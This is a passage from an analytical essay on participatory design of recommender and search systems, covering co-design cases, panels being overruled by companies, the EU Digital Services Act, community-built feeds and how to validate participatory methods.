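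The participants reacted to mock-ups and deliberately provocative statements, and the researchers turned the discussions into proposed measures. This is closer to consultation than to shared control, although the 2025 paper calls it co-design. The organisers chose well-known experts with ties to the archive from over 70 candidates, and somebody tracing a family's land might want simpler things than these experts did. The archive has no recommender yet, so there is no record of whether scholars would use results that challenge them.

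### Search designed with children

Participants had a larger role in designing the International Children's Digital Library, an online collection of children's books. *Children's input is vital to creating an online library*, a review of a 2005 paper by Allison Druin, describes how seven children aged 7 to 11 spent two years on the design team at the University of Maryland. The team also watched and interviewed 153 children as they searched library catalogues.

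The children influenced what the library collected as well as its interface, because they wanted books about other cultures and times. They did not distinguish fiction from nonfiction, but they looked for "scary stuff", for books that would make them feel a certain way, and for covers they remembered by colour. The team added categories to the catalogue so that children could search in these ways. The children's involvement appears to reach participation on the scale that Ekstrand and colleagues use.

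More than 90,000 people visited the site in its first year, and genre and colour, which the children had suggested, were the fourth and fifth most popular search categories. We can't tell from these figures whether visitors found better books. In *Children’s Interface Design for Searching and Browsing*, Hutchinson had first-, third- and fifth-graders use an interface that showed all the categories at once and another that made them work down through a hierarchy. When children could see all the categories at once, they made more searches that combined two conditions, such as a red cover and an animal story, and completed them faster.

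Popular search engines still interpret queries mainly as adults would. *Not Just Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a child who types "Sven movie". The child probably wants *Frozen*, which has a reindeer called Sven, but a search engine may correct "Sven" to "seven" and return *Se7en*, an R-rated film about gruesome murders. A child on the design team could have caught this. The mistake matters more because children working on open-ended tasks seldom look past the top results and tend to trust those most, according to *Beyond Retrieval* (2026).

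### Searching in a community's own terms

Typing a query requires a written language. Reitmaier, Kalarikalayil Raju and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages*, worked with a Banjara farming community in western India whose language, Gormati, has no script of its own. On the first of three visits, a researcher stayed with a family for five days with no particular technology in mind. The idea of spoken search came out of that stay, and the team decided to focus on topics such as farming.

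Community members then recorded spoken descriptions of photographs. A person can ask for a photograph aloud, and the system compares the sound of the query with the recordings, so nobody has to write or pick from a menu. The system needed less than four hours of recorded speech. In community trials, it returned reliable results and prompted people to think of other uses with the researchers. *Spoken Document Retrieval for an Unwritten Language* (2025) later tested a new matching method on the recordings and reports a top-five retrieval rate of 87.9%. This suggests the approach works technically, but the community would have to judge whether it is useful in daily life.

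Indigenous partners have also influenced how systems describe documents. In *IKTRACE* (2026), a project to identify Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, Inuit partners defined terms within their own knowledge system, so the project did not rely only on an existing list from Western science. The choice of terms matters for search because a document's subject headings determine which queries will find it.

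However, making data easier to find is not always a benefit. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) treats finding data and governing it as parts of the same task. Universities in New Zealand hold much data about Māori, and a community can't govern records it doesn't know exist. Once it has found them, it may want to restrict who else can find them. A standard relevance score would penalize a search system for leaving out useful records that are restricted, so the test collection would have to reflect the restrictions.

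### When the system writes the answer

When a search system returns a list of results, people choose what to read. Many systems now retrieve documents and have a language model write an answer from them, so the system also selects which passages to use and whether to answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, argues that improving the model that writes the answers is not enough if earlier steps have narrowed the range of communities and views it can draw on. People who rate only finished answers can easily overlook a missing view, so they should also see some of the documents that the system found but did not use.

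*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes six co-design workshops, held in Urdu at a college, for a chatbot about menstrual health. The facilitators put participants at ease by sharing myths they had once believed themselves. The workshops led the team to put the chatbot on WhatsApp, make it handle Urdu written in Roman letters and mixed with English, and base its answers on locally validated information. Two researchers and a doctor monitored the chat logs for errors. This was a sensible precaution, but users should help decide who reads their questions on such a private subject.

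*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policy professionals that draws on a collection chosen by an institution. AVA answers questions from over 4,000 World Bank reports and cites the page behind each claim. In a five-month trial, 2,259 people registered and asked 3,797 questions, fewer than two each on average. Sustained use was associated with self-reported savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week.

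Users trusted AVA partly because the reports came from the World Bank. A page reference only lets them confirm that a report makes a claim, not that the claim is true. If someone asked whether a project funded by the bank had harmed a village, the villagers might want the collection to include court records and local newspapers too.

**Showing citations.** In *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026), older adults who tried a co-designed chatbot for their residential community asked for citations, with one saying, "Show me the sources." Workshop participants could also help choose how sources appear. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026) compares four designs, including a plain link, a preview of the original post and references after individual sentences. The answer and the ranking of posts were the same in all four, so only the presentation differed. A workshop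 could easily copy this comparison, but should also have participants open some of the links, because Karnatak and colleagues cite earlier research in which many citations only partly supported the text.

AVA declines to answer if its reports don't support a claim, explains why and suggests what to try instead. Somebody has to decide how much support is enough. A team might, for example, compare two settings on 100 test questions.

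| Setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 78 | 12 | 10 |
| Strict | 67 | 3 | 30 |

The strict setting loses 11 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the strict setting is better only when a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The people who would act on the answers are better placed than engineers to judge that harm.

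The older adults' views suggest that one setting will not suit every question. They were comfortable asking the chatbot about community activities and repair instructions, but said they would avoid it for medical or financial matters. They might accept the lenient setting for activities and repairs, and want a referral to a person for medical and financial questions. The wording of a refusal also matters, since research cited by Karnatak and colleagues found that a bare refusal frustrates people more than one that redirects them. Residents could help write these messages because they are likely to know which office answers calls.

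## Who has the last word, before and after launch

The library's trial worked because everyone agreed on the limits in advance and the library kept to them. A commercial streaming company might not do the same. Suppose its panel of musicians and listeners decides that the fourth place in every list should go to a newcomer. Managers and engineers could undo that decision at several points without saying they had overruled the panel.

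| Stage | How the decision could fail | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Product goals | The team's target for the quarter is listening time, so nobody builds the rule | A named manager who has the rule among her own targets |
| Revenue | The company sells fourth place to record labels as advertising | A written list of places that are not for sale |
| Data access | The company shows the panel an average that hides the genres that lost out | A right to the agreed figures for each group |
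| A/B test | Listening time falls slightly, and the company drops the rule | A limit on acceptable losses, fixed before the test |
| Retraining | The updated model makes the rule ineffective | A target for the outcome, which someone checks every month |

The panel and the finance department could accept the same figures and still disagree in good faith about whether to launch. Suppose the company earns $500 million a year, and the A/B test shows that the rule reduces listening time by 0.4% but raises the number of newcomers who find five or more new listeners a month from 12 to 140. If revenue falls in proportion to listening time, the rule costs $2 million a year.

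The company may also watch several warning measures and stop a launch if any of them gets worse. If five independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless rule will fail 23% of the time. The panel should know beforehand which measures can stop a launch and be able to ask for a second test.

Retraining can make a bonus added to newcomers' scores ineffective, while a place reserved for newcomers still works as long as they remain among the candidates. Suppose the model gives a newcomer 0.60 and an established act 0.63. A bonus of 0.05 puts the newcomer ahead. If the retrained model gives them 0.55 and 0.70, the same bonus is no longer enough. An agreement that newcomers get at least 10% of exposure would therefore be safer than an agreement on the size of the bonus.

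### How much say participants have had

Participants rarely get to make decisions that a company could overrule. Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and major AI conferences for projects that used participatory methods. They reviewed 80 papers and recorded what each project let people decide.

| What happened | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
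| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Stakeholders helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community stakeholders took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Stakeholders could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Stakeholders discussed early on how they would take part | 0 |

Sixty-eight projects asked about people's preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of them asked only once. The count for ruling out AI is zero partly because the review included only papers on the design of an AI system, which probably excluded projects whose participants had rejected AI. The counts also describe published research, which may differ from what companies do privately.

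Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to share more power than they did. One said that performance targets "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down". Another, who worked in arts and entertainment, admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. University researchers faced other constraints, such as semester-long projects and funding that could run out before their relationship with a community had developed.

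Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts for *Going public*. They found that participation was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Interviewees most often mentioned consultation, generally with experts in a field rather than members of the public. It was often unclear who was responsible for participation, and people who championed it got little recognition. One practitioner's company funded a participatory project well, but then told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

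Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. Some interviewees worried about giving away intellectual property, and one said that years of bad headlines had not affected the share price. The sample is small and fairly old, with twelve people interviewed between September 2022 and January 2023, three of whom did not allow quotation. But most interviewees were already interested in participation, which makes it more significant that they could describe so little of it.

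Interviewees found it hard to consult the public about general-purpose AI because nobody could say where people would use it. This should be less of a problem for recommenders. A music feed, for example, has an obvious use, and musicians know what they want from it.

### Can participation make things worse?

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which talk of participation hides an arrangement that mainly benefits the organiser. On this view, a powerless panel may be worse than no panel. The streaming company gets ideas, free testing and a reputation for listening. When a musician later complains about the ranking, the company can reply that musicians helped to design it, which makes the system harder to criticise.

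Birhane and colleagues show that participation without a redistribution of power is an old problem. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and cited the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. In the 1970s and 80s, large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology because it produced better products more cheaply, but the workers who took part did not necessarily benefit. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" ranks forms of citizen participation from manipulation up to citizen control. She called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

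Even a project that participants run themselves can benefit outsiders. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community where over 400 people from more than 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. But because they shared their data, companies with more computing power could use it to build products and take most of the profit.

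Sloane and colleagues add that software companies want products that reach new markets without a proportional rise in costs, whereas good participation has to start again in each new place. They also point out that users already work for machine learning systems whenever their clicks supply training data, usually without pay or real consent. Inviting twelve people to a workshop hardly changes who contributes and who decides when the company is also learning from the behaviour of millions.

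These objections are convincing where the organiser has promised nothing, but a company can partly answer them with a binding commitment. Before the first meeting, it could sign an agreement that lists the decisions the panel controls, the losses the company will accept and what happens if it breaks the agreement. Participants also need a way to enforce it. Musicians who license their songs collectively could make the agreement a condition of the licence, much as the Māori community kept control of its recordings by refusing to hand them over. Listeners have less bargaining power unless they can leave the service as a group.

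For decisions it keeps for itself, the company could publish its reasons for rejecting proposals. An entry might record that the panel asked for a second reserved place, that the head of product refused because skips rose from 34% to 41% in a test, and that the panel can ask again in six months. Musicians could then dispute the test or suggest a different position. The company could still give weak reasons, but the request would be on public record. Sloane and colleagues propose something similar for the whole field, a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation.

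Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with small systems for well-defined uses, where the people affected can meet more easily and the operator may not depend on advertising. Participation in small projects can also be token, as many of those in the review by Delgado and colleagues show. But even limited influence can be worthwhile. The children who helped design the International Children's Digital Library did not own it, but they changed what it collected and how other children could search it.

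### A few dozen people and a billion users

A global platform can't invite everyone, and a small panel will leave some groups out. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random panel of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of its members. A panel of 300 reduces this chance to 5%, but may include only two or three of them. Small panels also give only rough estimates of opinion. If half of all users favour a rule, the share in a random panel of 50 will typically fall between 36% and 64%.

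A random sample of 1,000 people could measure the opinion of a billion users about as well as that of a city, because a sample's accuracy barely depends on the size of the population. The harder problem is that a billion people don't share a language, a music scene or a set of laws, and they never agreed to let a panel decide for them.

**Local designs that connect.** Ekstrand and colleagues expect global designs to grow out of many smaller ones. Mastodon, a social network made up of separately run servers, already works somewhat like this, since each server can set its own moderation rules and its members can still follow people on other servers. Masakhane produced benchmarks for translation from English into 39 languages by relying on people who spoke them. This approach brings in local knowledge, but it can also neglect people who don't belong to any one local group. For example, if every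 city reserves places for its own acts, a touring band may not get one anywhere.

Groves and colleagues mention two examples of representative panels. The Royal Society of Arts and Google DeepMind ran a citizens' jury on algorithmic decision-making, and the Behavioural Insights Team worked with Meta on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation. Such panels give people time to learn and change their minds, which suits questions about ranking. The organiser usually still chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. A panel for a recommender should probably over-represent small groups that have a lot to lose and report their views separately, because random selection would mostly pick listeners.

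Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its governing documents, and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals, which included ending such votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes. Because the threshold was unreachable, the vote was in practice a consultation, but with no threshold, well under 1% of users would have decided for everyone.

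Questions put to a vote also have to be short, and on a music service, listeners would easily outvote musicians. A platform could combine these methods by having a panel work out the options, local groups adapt them, and all users vote occasionally on whether to renew the panel's powers. This would let users dismiss the panel, although they would not all take part in its decisions.

### Review after launch

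The ranking will drift no matter who makes the original decision, so participants need the continuing role in monitoring that Ekstrand and colleagues propose. On the streaming service, software could calculate newcomers' exposure every day and alert the engineers and the panel if it stayed below 10% for a week. The panel would meet every three months and whenever the company wanted to change the objective function. Between meetings, a change that broke one of the panel's limits would lapse after 14 days unless the panel approved it. This would let engineers fix urgent problems without making every emergency change permanent.

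Musicians also need to see more than their own results. Ekstrand and colleagues note that most research on explaining recommendations is about why a user saw a particular item. Much less of it is about how the whole system behaves, and it rarely covers what providers need to know.

Public auditing doesn't rely on the company's own figures, but some rules are much easier to audit than others. If every list must contain a newcomer, listeners can submit screenshots, and anyone can count the lists without one. If the company quietly dropped the rule from 5% of lists, a random sample of 100 lists would include at least one violation 99% of the time. Volunteers aren't a random sample, but any violation in their screenshots would still prove that the rule had been broken. A target such as "newcomers get 10% of all exposure" is harder to check, because the volunteers' lists may differ from everyone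 else's. A panel that distrusts the company should therefore prefer rules that outsiders can verify from a single list.

Participation takes time, and people have other work to do. For *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at a local newsroom in continental Europe about the arrival of AI tools. Eight said they would take part in decisions only under certain conditions, such as paid time for it. They cared most about what the newsroom would permit, who would decide, and what would happen when something went wrong. Few wanted to configure the technology. One journalist was interested in the discussions but did not want to become a coordinator, because "I'm a journalist".

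Sorrentino and colleagues propose replacing the ladder of participation with a grid. One axis shows depth, from defining policy through shaping processes and co-design to building shared infrastructure. The other shows scope, from one newsroom to several, then the whole industry and the public. People can choose a square and move in any direction. For example, a court reporter might only help write her own newsroom's policy on how a news recommender treats local stories, while an editor works with three other newsrooms on a shared measure of original reporting.

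The framework also has five principles:

- Give people credit for taking part without penalising those who decline.
- Revisit the values behind the system regularly.
- Offer training when a decision requires it.
- Let human judgment override the AI.
- Keep records that show how people's contributions affected the outcome.

The wider scope matters because newsrooms often buy their tools. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) divides AI systems into a foundation that many products share, a "subfloor" where people in one field can work together, and a surface that users see. Sorrentino and colleagues apply this to journalism, where participation tends to stay at the surface. Forty newspapers negotiating together might get a supplier to change how it trains a ranking model, which one small newspaper can't do alone.

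The grid is a useful way to plan participation without exhausting everyone, but it comes from a single newsroom and nobody has tested it. Volunteers will often be people with spare time, so a music panel would still need paid places for those with two jobs. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no consequences for anyone who ignores it.

### What European law requires

Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by a private company can't replace democratic institutions, in which people have rights and decision-makers answer to them. A regulator can impose consequences, and the most relevant law for recommenders is the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU population visits monthly (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and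 Roblox to the platforms covered by these rules, and ChatGPT to the search engines.

Article 34 obliges these companies to assess the systemic risks that their services create, including through their recommender systems, and Article 35 obliges them to reduce those risks. Recital 90, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90*, says that companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected. "Where appropriate", they should also involve representatives of users and of other affected groups, along with independent experts and civil society organisations.

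This is a weak form of participation. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, and "where appropriate" gives the company wide discretion. The recital also gives the people consulted no power over the outcome. A company could consult a musicians' association, hear that the ranking buries newcomers, and leave it unchanged.

The companies' published reports suggest that consultation has had little visible effect. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examines how Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X dealt with risks to elections and public debate in their November 2025 reports. The companies often mentioned stakeholders, but gave no traceable evidence that anyone's input had changed a measure. On a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", Liberties and EPD rated Meta "weak" for openness about governance and stakeholders, and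 rated Google and LinkedIn "limited", one step higher. They found recommender systems the hardest part to assess because the companies published no figures on, for example, how diverse people's feeds were.

Both organisations campaign on these issues, and a company may have acted on advice without saying so, but outsiders can't give it credit for changes they can't see. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that companies explain what feedback they received and how it affected their response. A joint statement published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2024) had already called for companies to report the number and type of people consulted and the outcome of each consultation. Under these proposals, the law's reporting system would include the kind of reasons that a good participatory project publishes.

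Enforcement has reached recommenders more directly. On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission found TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of leading people through repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission had already criticised TikTok's addictive design in February. Although the findings are not a final decision, they show that a regulator can challenge the design of a ranking, which no user panel has the legal power to do. They don't give TikTok's users a role in designing a replacement.

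The next round of reports came out at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of the documents, which people can connect to an AI assistant and search, with page references to the originals. A musicians' association could ask which platforms consulted artists, then read the passages itself. Companies must also publish reports by independent auditors, and the Act lets approved researchers request access to platform data. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats risk management as a political contest and maps how different groups can take part. An association that has no success with a company's own consultation may achieve more with a well-documented complaint to a regulator than with another workshop.

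### Leaving the platform unfinished

Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) argue in *Information Access of the Oppressed* that none of this goes far enough, because participatory design leaves power with technologists, who set the terms of participation and can block proposals they dislike. They worry most that a government or a wealthy owner can capture a central platform and use it to influence what millions of people believe. A participatory panel would not prevent this, because whoever captured the platform could dismiss the panel.

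Mitra and colleagues draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised schools for treating students as empty accounts into which teachers deposit knowledge. Freire wanted teachers and students to examine the students' situation together and then act to change it. Mitra and colleagues see a similar divide between technologists and users. They define technologists as people who can change a system and users as people who have to ask for changes, so a professional programmer is still a user of a feed she can't alter.

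Mitra and colleagues' alternative, Freirean design, deliberately leaves a platform unfinished. Communities could build their own ranking, moderation and search components, and reuse or replace one another's. Anyone could combine components without asking permission, though a community could withdraw its own work from a combination it objected to. Technologists would explain risks and keep the system open to change, but would not decide its purpose. Ekstrand and colleagues, by contrast, want designers to build with communities.

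This would solve the problem of the overruled panel by removing product managers' authority to overrule it. But it would create other problems, and no working system uses the proposal yet.

**Maintenance.** Suppose a community ranking service costs $50 a month to host and needs ten hours of paid work a month at $30 an hour, for a total of $4,200 a year. Five communities sharing one service would pay $840 each, so reusing components, as Mitra and colleagues propose, could also lower costs. They also want contributors to be compensated, but don't specify where the money would come from. Web search is even harder to maintain because no neighbourhood group can index the web. A shared index with community rankings on top seems more realistic. Mitra and colleagues think some of the necessary technology could come from OpenWebSearch.EU, a European project to reduce dependence on a few large search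 companies, though they criticise its focus on European interests.

Mitra and colleagues argue that marginalised communities often have skills that outsiders overlook, and that lack of money and access holds them back more than lack of ability. Masakhane is evidence for this. But many people don't want to run anything. When large numbers of Twitter users moved to Mastodon in 2022, many felt unprepared even to choose a server. An open platform therefore needs good defaults, and whoever sets them has much of the power the design was supposed to remove.

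**Capture by majorities.** A community can treat its own minorities badly. If established acts dominate a musicians' association, they can vote to keep its feed for themselves. Newcomers could leave and start their own feed, but most listeners might stay behind. Mitra and colleagues recognise that oppressors, as well as the oppressed, can use an open platform. They call for democratic governance that resists capture but don't specify how it would work. They also commit the platform to siding with the oppressed, which could conflict with what a community votes for.

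Freirean design is more persuasive as an argument that people should be able to leave a service than as a complete replacement for participatory design. Panel members bargain better when they could take their data and their audience elsewhere, though most would probably still prefer a service that somebody else maintains.

### Building one's own feed

Part of this already exists in social media. Mitra and colleagues point to Bluesky, whose protocol lets outside developers build services that work with the network, including ones for blogging, scientific preprints and photographs. Developers can also supply custom feeds. When someone opens one, the Bluesky app requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the feed's server, then fetches and displays the posts. The people who run the server choose the ranking rule, so a folk club can offer its own feed without building a social network.

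A programmer can now write such a rule directly, and someone who can't program can ask an AI coding assistant to write it or use a tool like Bonsai, which starts from a plain-language description of the feed. Plain language makes it easy to begin, but a description like "new local folk, nothing too commercial" leaves a lot unspecified. A group could run the rule on 100 saved posts, mark the mistakes and revise the description before publishing both the description and the code. It should repeat this test whenever the language model changes, because the same description may then produce a different feed.

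Small groups face another difficulty, which is that they have little data. A model that learns from clicks will struggle with 200 members. Ekstrand and colleagues call for recommendation methods that work without large records of behaviour, and for tools that let communities adjust a recommender with little or no code. For now, a simple formula may be the best choice. The folk club could score each song from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the genre, how new it is and how rarely the feed has shown it, then combine the three:

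$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{fit} + 0.2 \times \text{newness} + 0.3 \times \text{rarity}$$

Members can argue about these weights at a meeting and see the effect the same evening, which they can't do with a commercial model that has millions of parameters.

But a community feed only reaches the people who choose it. Suppose the city library let musicians run a feed that recommended only the 340 newcomers, and that this feed produced 3% of the library's 10,000 monthly lists. With ten songs per list, each newcomer would appear about 9 times a month. Reserving one place for a newcomer in everybody's default list would raise that to about 29. The separate feed would have to produce 10% of all lists to match that, but most people never change their recommender settings.

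## What validation across applications would require

A folk club starting its own feed would probably rather borrow a proven method for making decisions together than invent one. Ekstrand and colleagues put this need first on their list for future research, asking for tools and methods "validated across multiple applications". They don't say how to validate them, and the claim that a workshop method works could mean four different things.

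| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The method captures what people think | Ask again later, and ask in a different way |
| What people say changes the design | Trace each suggestion, and compare the result with what designers would have built anyway |
| The changed system serves people better | Compare it with systems made in other ways |
| The method works elsewhere | Have new facilitators run it in a new application |

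A method can pass one test and fail the next. A facilitator might record musicians' wishes accurately, only for a manager to ignore them. Or the manager might follow them and end up with a service that fewer people want to use.

### Would people say the same thing next week?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how consistently people answer a hard moral question. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

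In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on the three pairs that divided people. Random answers would score about 59% over 20 repeats, because the measure counts whichever answer came up more often. People were less consistent when they found a choice difficult. Models fitted to different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

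Workshop organizers should expect this kind of inconsistency, because workshops mostly deal with questions that divide people. If a musician gives her usual answer 86% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences would get 14% of her answers wrong. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals. Random changes in answers would largely cancel out in a survey of thousands, but they may not among eight people who meet once.

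The library could test its method by bringing back two of the paper lists a week later, with the songs in a different starting order. But workshops are also supposed to change people's minds, so a changed answer may reflect learning rather than noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a follow-up to the kidney research, notes that most work on fitting AI to people's moral preferences neglects changes over time. To separate the two, the library could ask some people the same questions twice without a discussion in between. If 14% of their answers change, and 30% change among people who had the discussion, the discussion probably accounts for about half of the second group's changes.

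The other test is to ask people about their priorities in a different way. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compares interviews, focus groups and a survey as ways to find out what people want software to explain. It also varies when participants see a ready-made list of possible needs. They named the largest number of distinct needs when they answered freely first and saw the list afterwards. A ranking workshop could copy this order by asking musicians what seems unfair before showing them any fairness measures. But a longer list of needs isn't necessarily more accurate. Agreement between interviews and a workshop on the same priorities would be more reassuring, particularly with different facilitators, since one facilitator could steer both.

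The results of either test should include how much people within a group disagree, because a workshop's summary of "what musicians want" could stay the same from week to week and still describe very few of them. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) collected 837 people's preferences about how to judge a job-matching model, then grouped people by their answers instead of assuming that everyone in the same role agreed.

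### Tracing a suggestion to the ranking

The library numbers every remark in its workshops, so it can track what happened to each. If 40 remarks lead to 12 changes in the ranking rule, the engineer might have made most of those changes anyway. To check this, before the first session she can write down the rule she plans to build and give it to someone else to keep. Afterwards, she runs that rule and the final one for the same 100 listeners. If 95 of them get the same ten songs in the same order, the workshops barely affected the ranking, however many remarks led to changes.

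Two engineers working separately would write different rules, so some difference would appear even without a workshop. If their lists typically differ by three songs in ten, a co-designed list that differs from an engineer's list by three is no evidence that the participants had any influence. The comparison therefore needs several rules that engineers wrote without participants. Someone also has to check that the changes went in the direction participants asked for.

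### Evidence from earlier projects

In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 participatory AI projects from around the world to learn how participation relates to trust, an attitude people have, and to trustworthiness, a property of the system. They describe which tasks projects have shared with participants, from defining the problem to auditing the result, and explain how sharing each one might help. For instance, people who helped choose the training data would know what it leaves out. These mechanisms are plausible, but Magana Arango and Shilton did not measure whether they worked, and they call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven".

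The review also can't show how often participation succeeds, because Magana Arango and Shilton searched for a variety of projects and stopped when they found no new kinds. Only 57 of the 95 projects described their methods in much detail.

Research on workplace software has a longer record of measuring outcomes. *User Involvement and MIS Success*, a 1984 review by Ives and Olson, covered 22 studies, of which only 36% found that involving users helped. It concluded that, until better studies arrived, practitioners would have to rely on intuition, experience and "unsubstantiated prescriptions". Later reviews were more favourable. *The effect of user engagement on system success*, which combined 25 studies, found moderate positive correlations between participation and four measures of success, including system quality and use. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*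 (He and King, 2008) combined 82 studies and called participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with larger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

*A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 studies. The abstract lists 52 as positive, 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain. The body of the paper gives 59, 7 and 21, as does an earlier version, *User involvement in software development and system success*. Most of the studies were favourable by either count, but 46 were surveys and only 11 were experiments. A well-run project may have both time to involve users and a good chance of success, so a survey could find a correlation between involvement and success even if involvement made no difference. The most common measure of success was user satisfaction, which may be higher among people who took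 part simply because someone listened to them.

These reviews also mostly concern systems for an organisation's own staff. Accounts clerks who help design their software don't compete with one another for a place on its screen the way musicians in a catalogue do.

DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues came closer to measuring the effects on people who took no part in the design. In *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (2016), they combined 61 studies of 58 games that encourage healthy habits. Each study randomly assigned people to a game or a control condition.

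| How users took part in the design | Effect on players' behaviour (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gave input from an early stage, or were equal partners | 0.075 | 0.017 to 0.133 |
| Only tested a version that experts had designed | 0.520 | 0.150 to 0.890 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average player of a participatory game did better than about 53% of the control group, compared with 70% for a game that users had only tested. Participatory games also had a smaller effect on players' confidence that they could change their habits than games made without user involvement (0.171 against 0.384).

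These results are disappointing for participatory design, but the studies randomised who played each game, not how it was designed. Teams may choose participatory design for audiences that are harder to reach. The estimate for games that users only tested is also very uncertain. Co-design was associated with larger effects when users helped create the game's challenge, and with smaller ones when they designed its characters or world. If recommenders are similar, participants might contribute more by working on the ranking rule than on the interface, where AI projects usually involve them. But DeSmet and colleagues made many such comparisons, and a few of these differences could have arisen by chance.

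Researchers have also directly compared a publicly designed system with one designed by its developers, although not for ranking. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on principles drawn from public input. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equivalent or even superior to that of a model trained on principles Anthropic had compiled, and notes that the process let the majority decide which principles would apply. This is encouraging, but it compares one public process with one company's choice. A second public process might have produced a worse model, and further testing of the first two models could not reveal that.

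### A trial in four applications

Comparing methods would require many teams to build rankers for the same services, with each team randomly assigned a method. Suppose the library writes up its two-session workshop as a playbook and shares it with a news service, a job site, a larger music service and an archive. Each recruits nine designer-engineer pairs and randomly assigns three pairs to each of the three methods.

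| Way of working | What the pair does | Who decides on the ranking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Designer-only | Works from the data and its own judgment | The pair |
| User research | Interviews eight people, for five hours each in total | The pair |
| Co-design | Holds workshops with eight people, for five hours each | The participants and the pair together |

This would produce 36 rankers. Every pair at a service would have the same data, the same two weeks and the same list of permitted changes. The pairs in the user-research group would get an experienced interviewer, to match the facilitator the co-design pairs get. Paying participants $30 an hour would cost $28,800 in total, much less than the cost of 72 weeks of designers' and engineers' time.

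The user-research group helps separate two effects of a workshop: giving designers information and giving participants power. If user research and co-design do equally well, and both beat the designers working alone, the benefit probably came from the information. If co-design does better than user research, sharing the decision seems to add something. Without the user-research group, a company could reasonably suspect that a few interviews would have worked just as well.

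Each application would bring different people into the workshop and give them a different problem.

| Application | Possible participants | A decision for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| News | Readers and local journalists | How much local reporting should everyone see? |
| Jobs | Candidates, recruiters and employers | Should the list include jobs that a candidate wants but is unlikely to get? |
| Music | Listeners, established acts and newcomers | Should newcomers have a reserved place? |
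| Archive search | Scholars, archivists and family historians | How often should documents that nobody has opened appear near the top? |

The facilitators should be people who did not write the playbook and who work only from its text. Otherwise, a good result might come from a talented facilitator who would not be available to other teams. Facilitators should also record each departure from the instructions. If all twelve workshops have to drop the same activity, the playbook needs a revision and another trial.

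Four applications are too few to prove that co-design works for recommenders in general. Even if it made no difference, it would come out ahead of user research in all four about one time in 16. A result like that would still justify more trials. A mixed result could be just as useful, for example if co-design helped in music, where providers compete for attention, but not in the archive.

### Why 96 people can count as 40

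Each of the twelve co-design workshops has eight participants, or 96 in all. People in the same workshop will give more similar answers than people in different workshops, because they have the same facilitator, hear the same arguments, and can all be influenced by one persuasive musician. The 96 participants therefore don't provide 96 independent opinions about the method.

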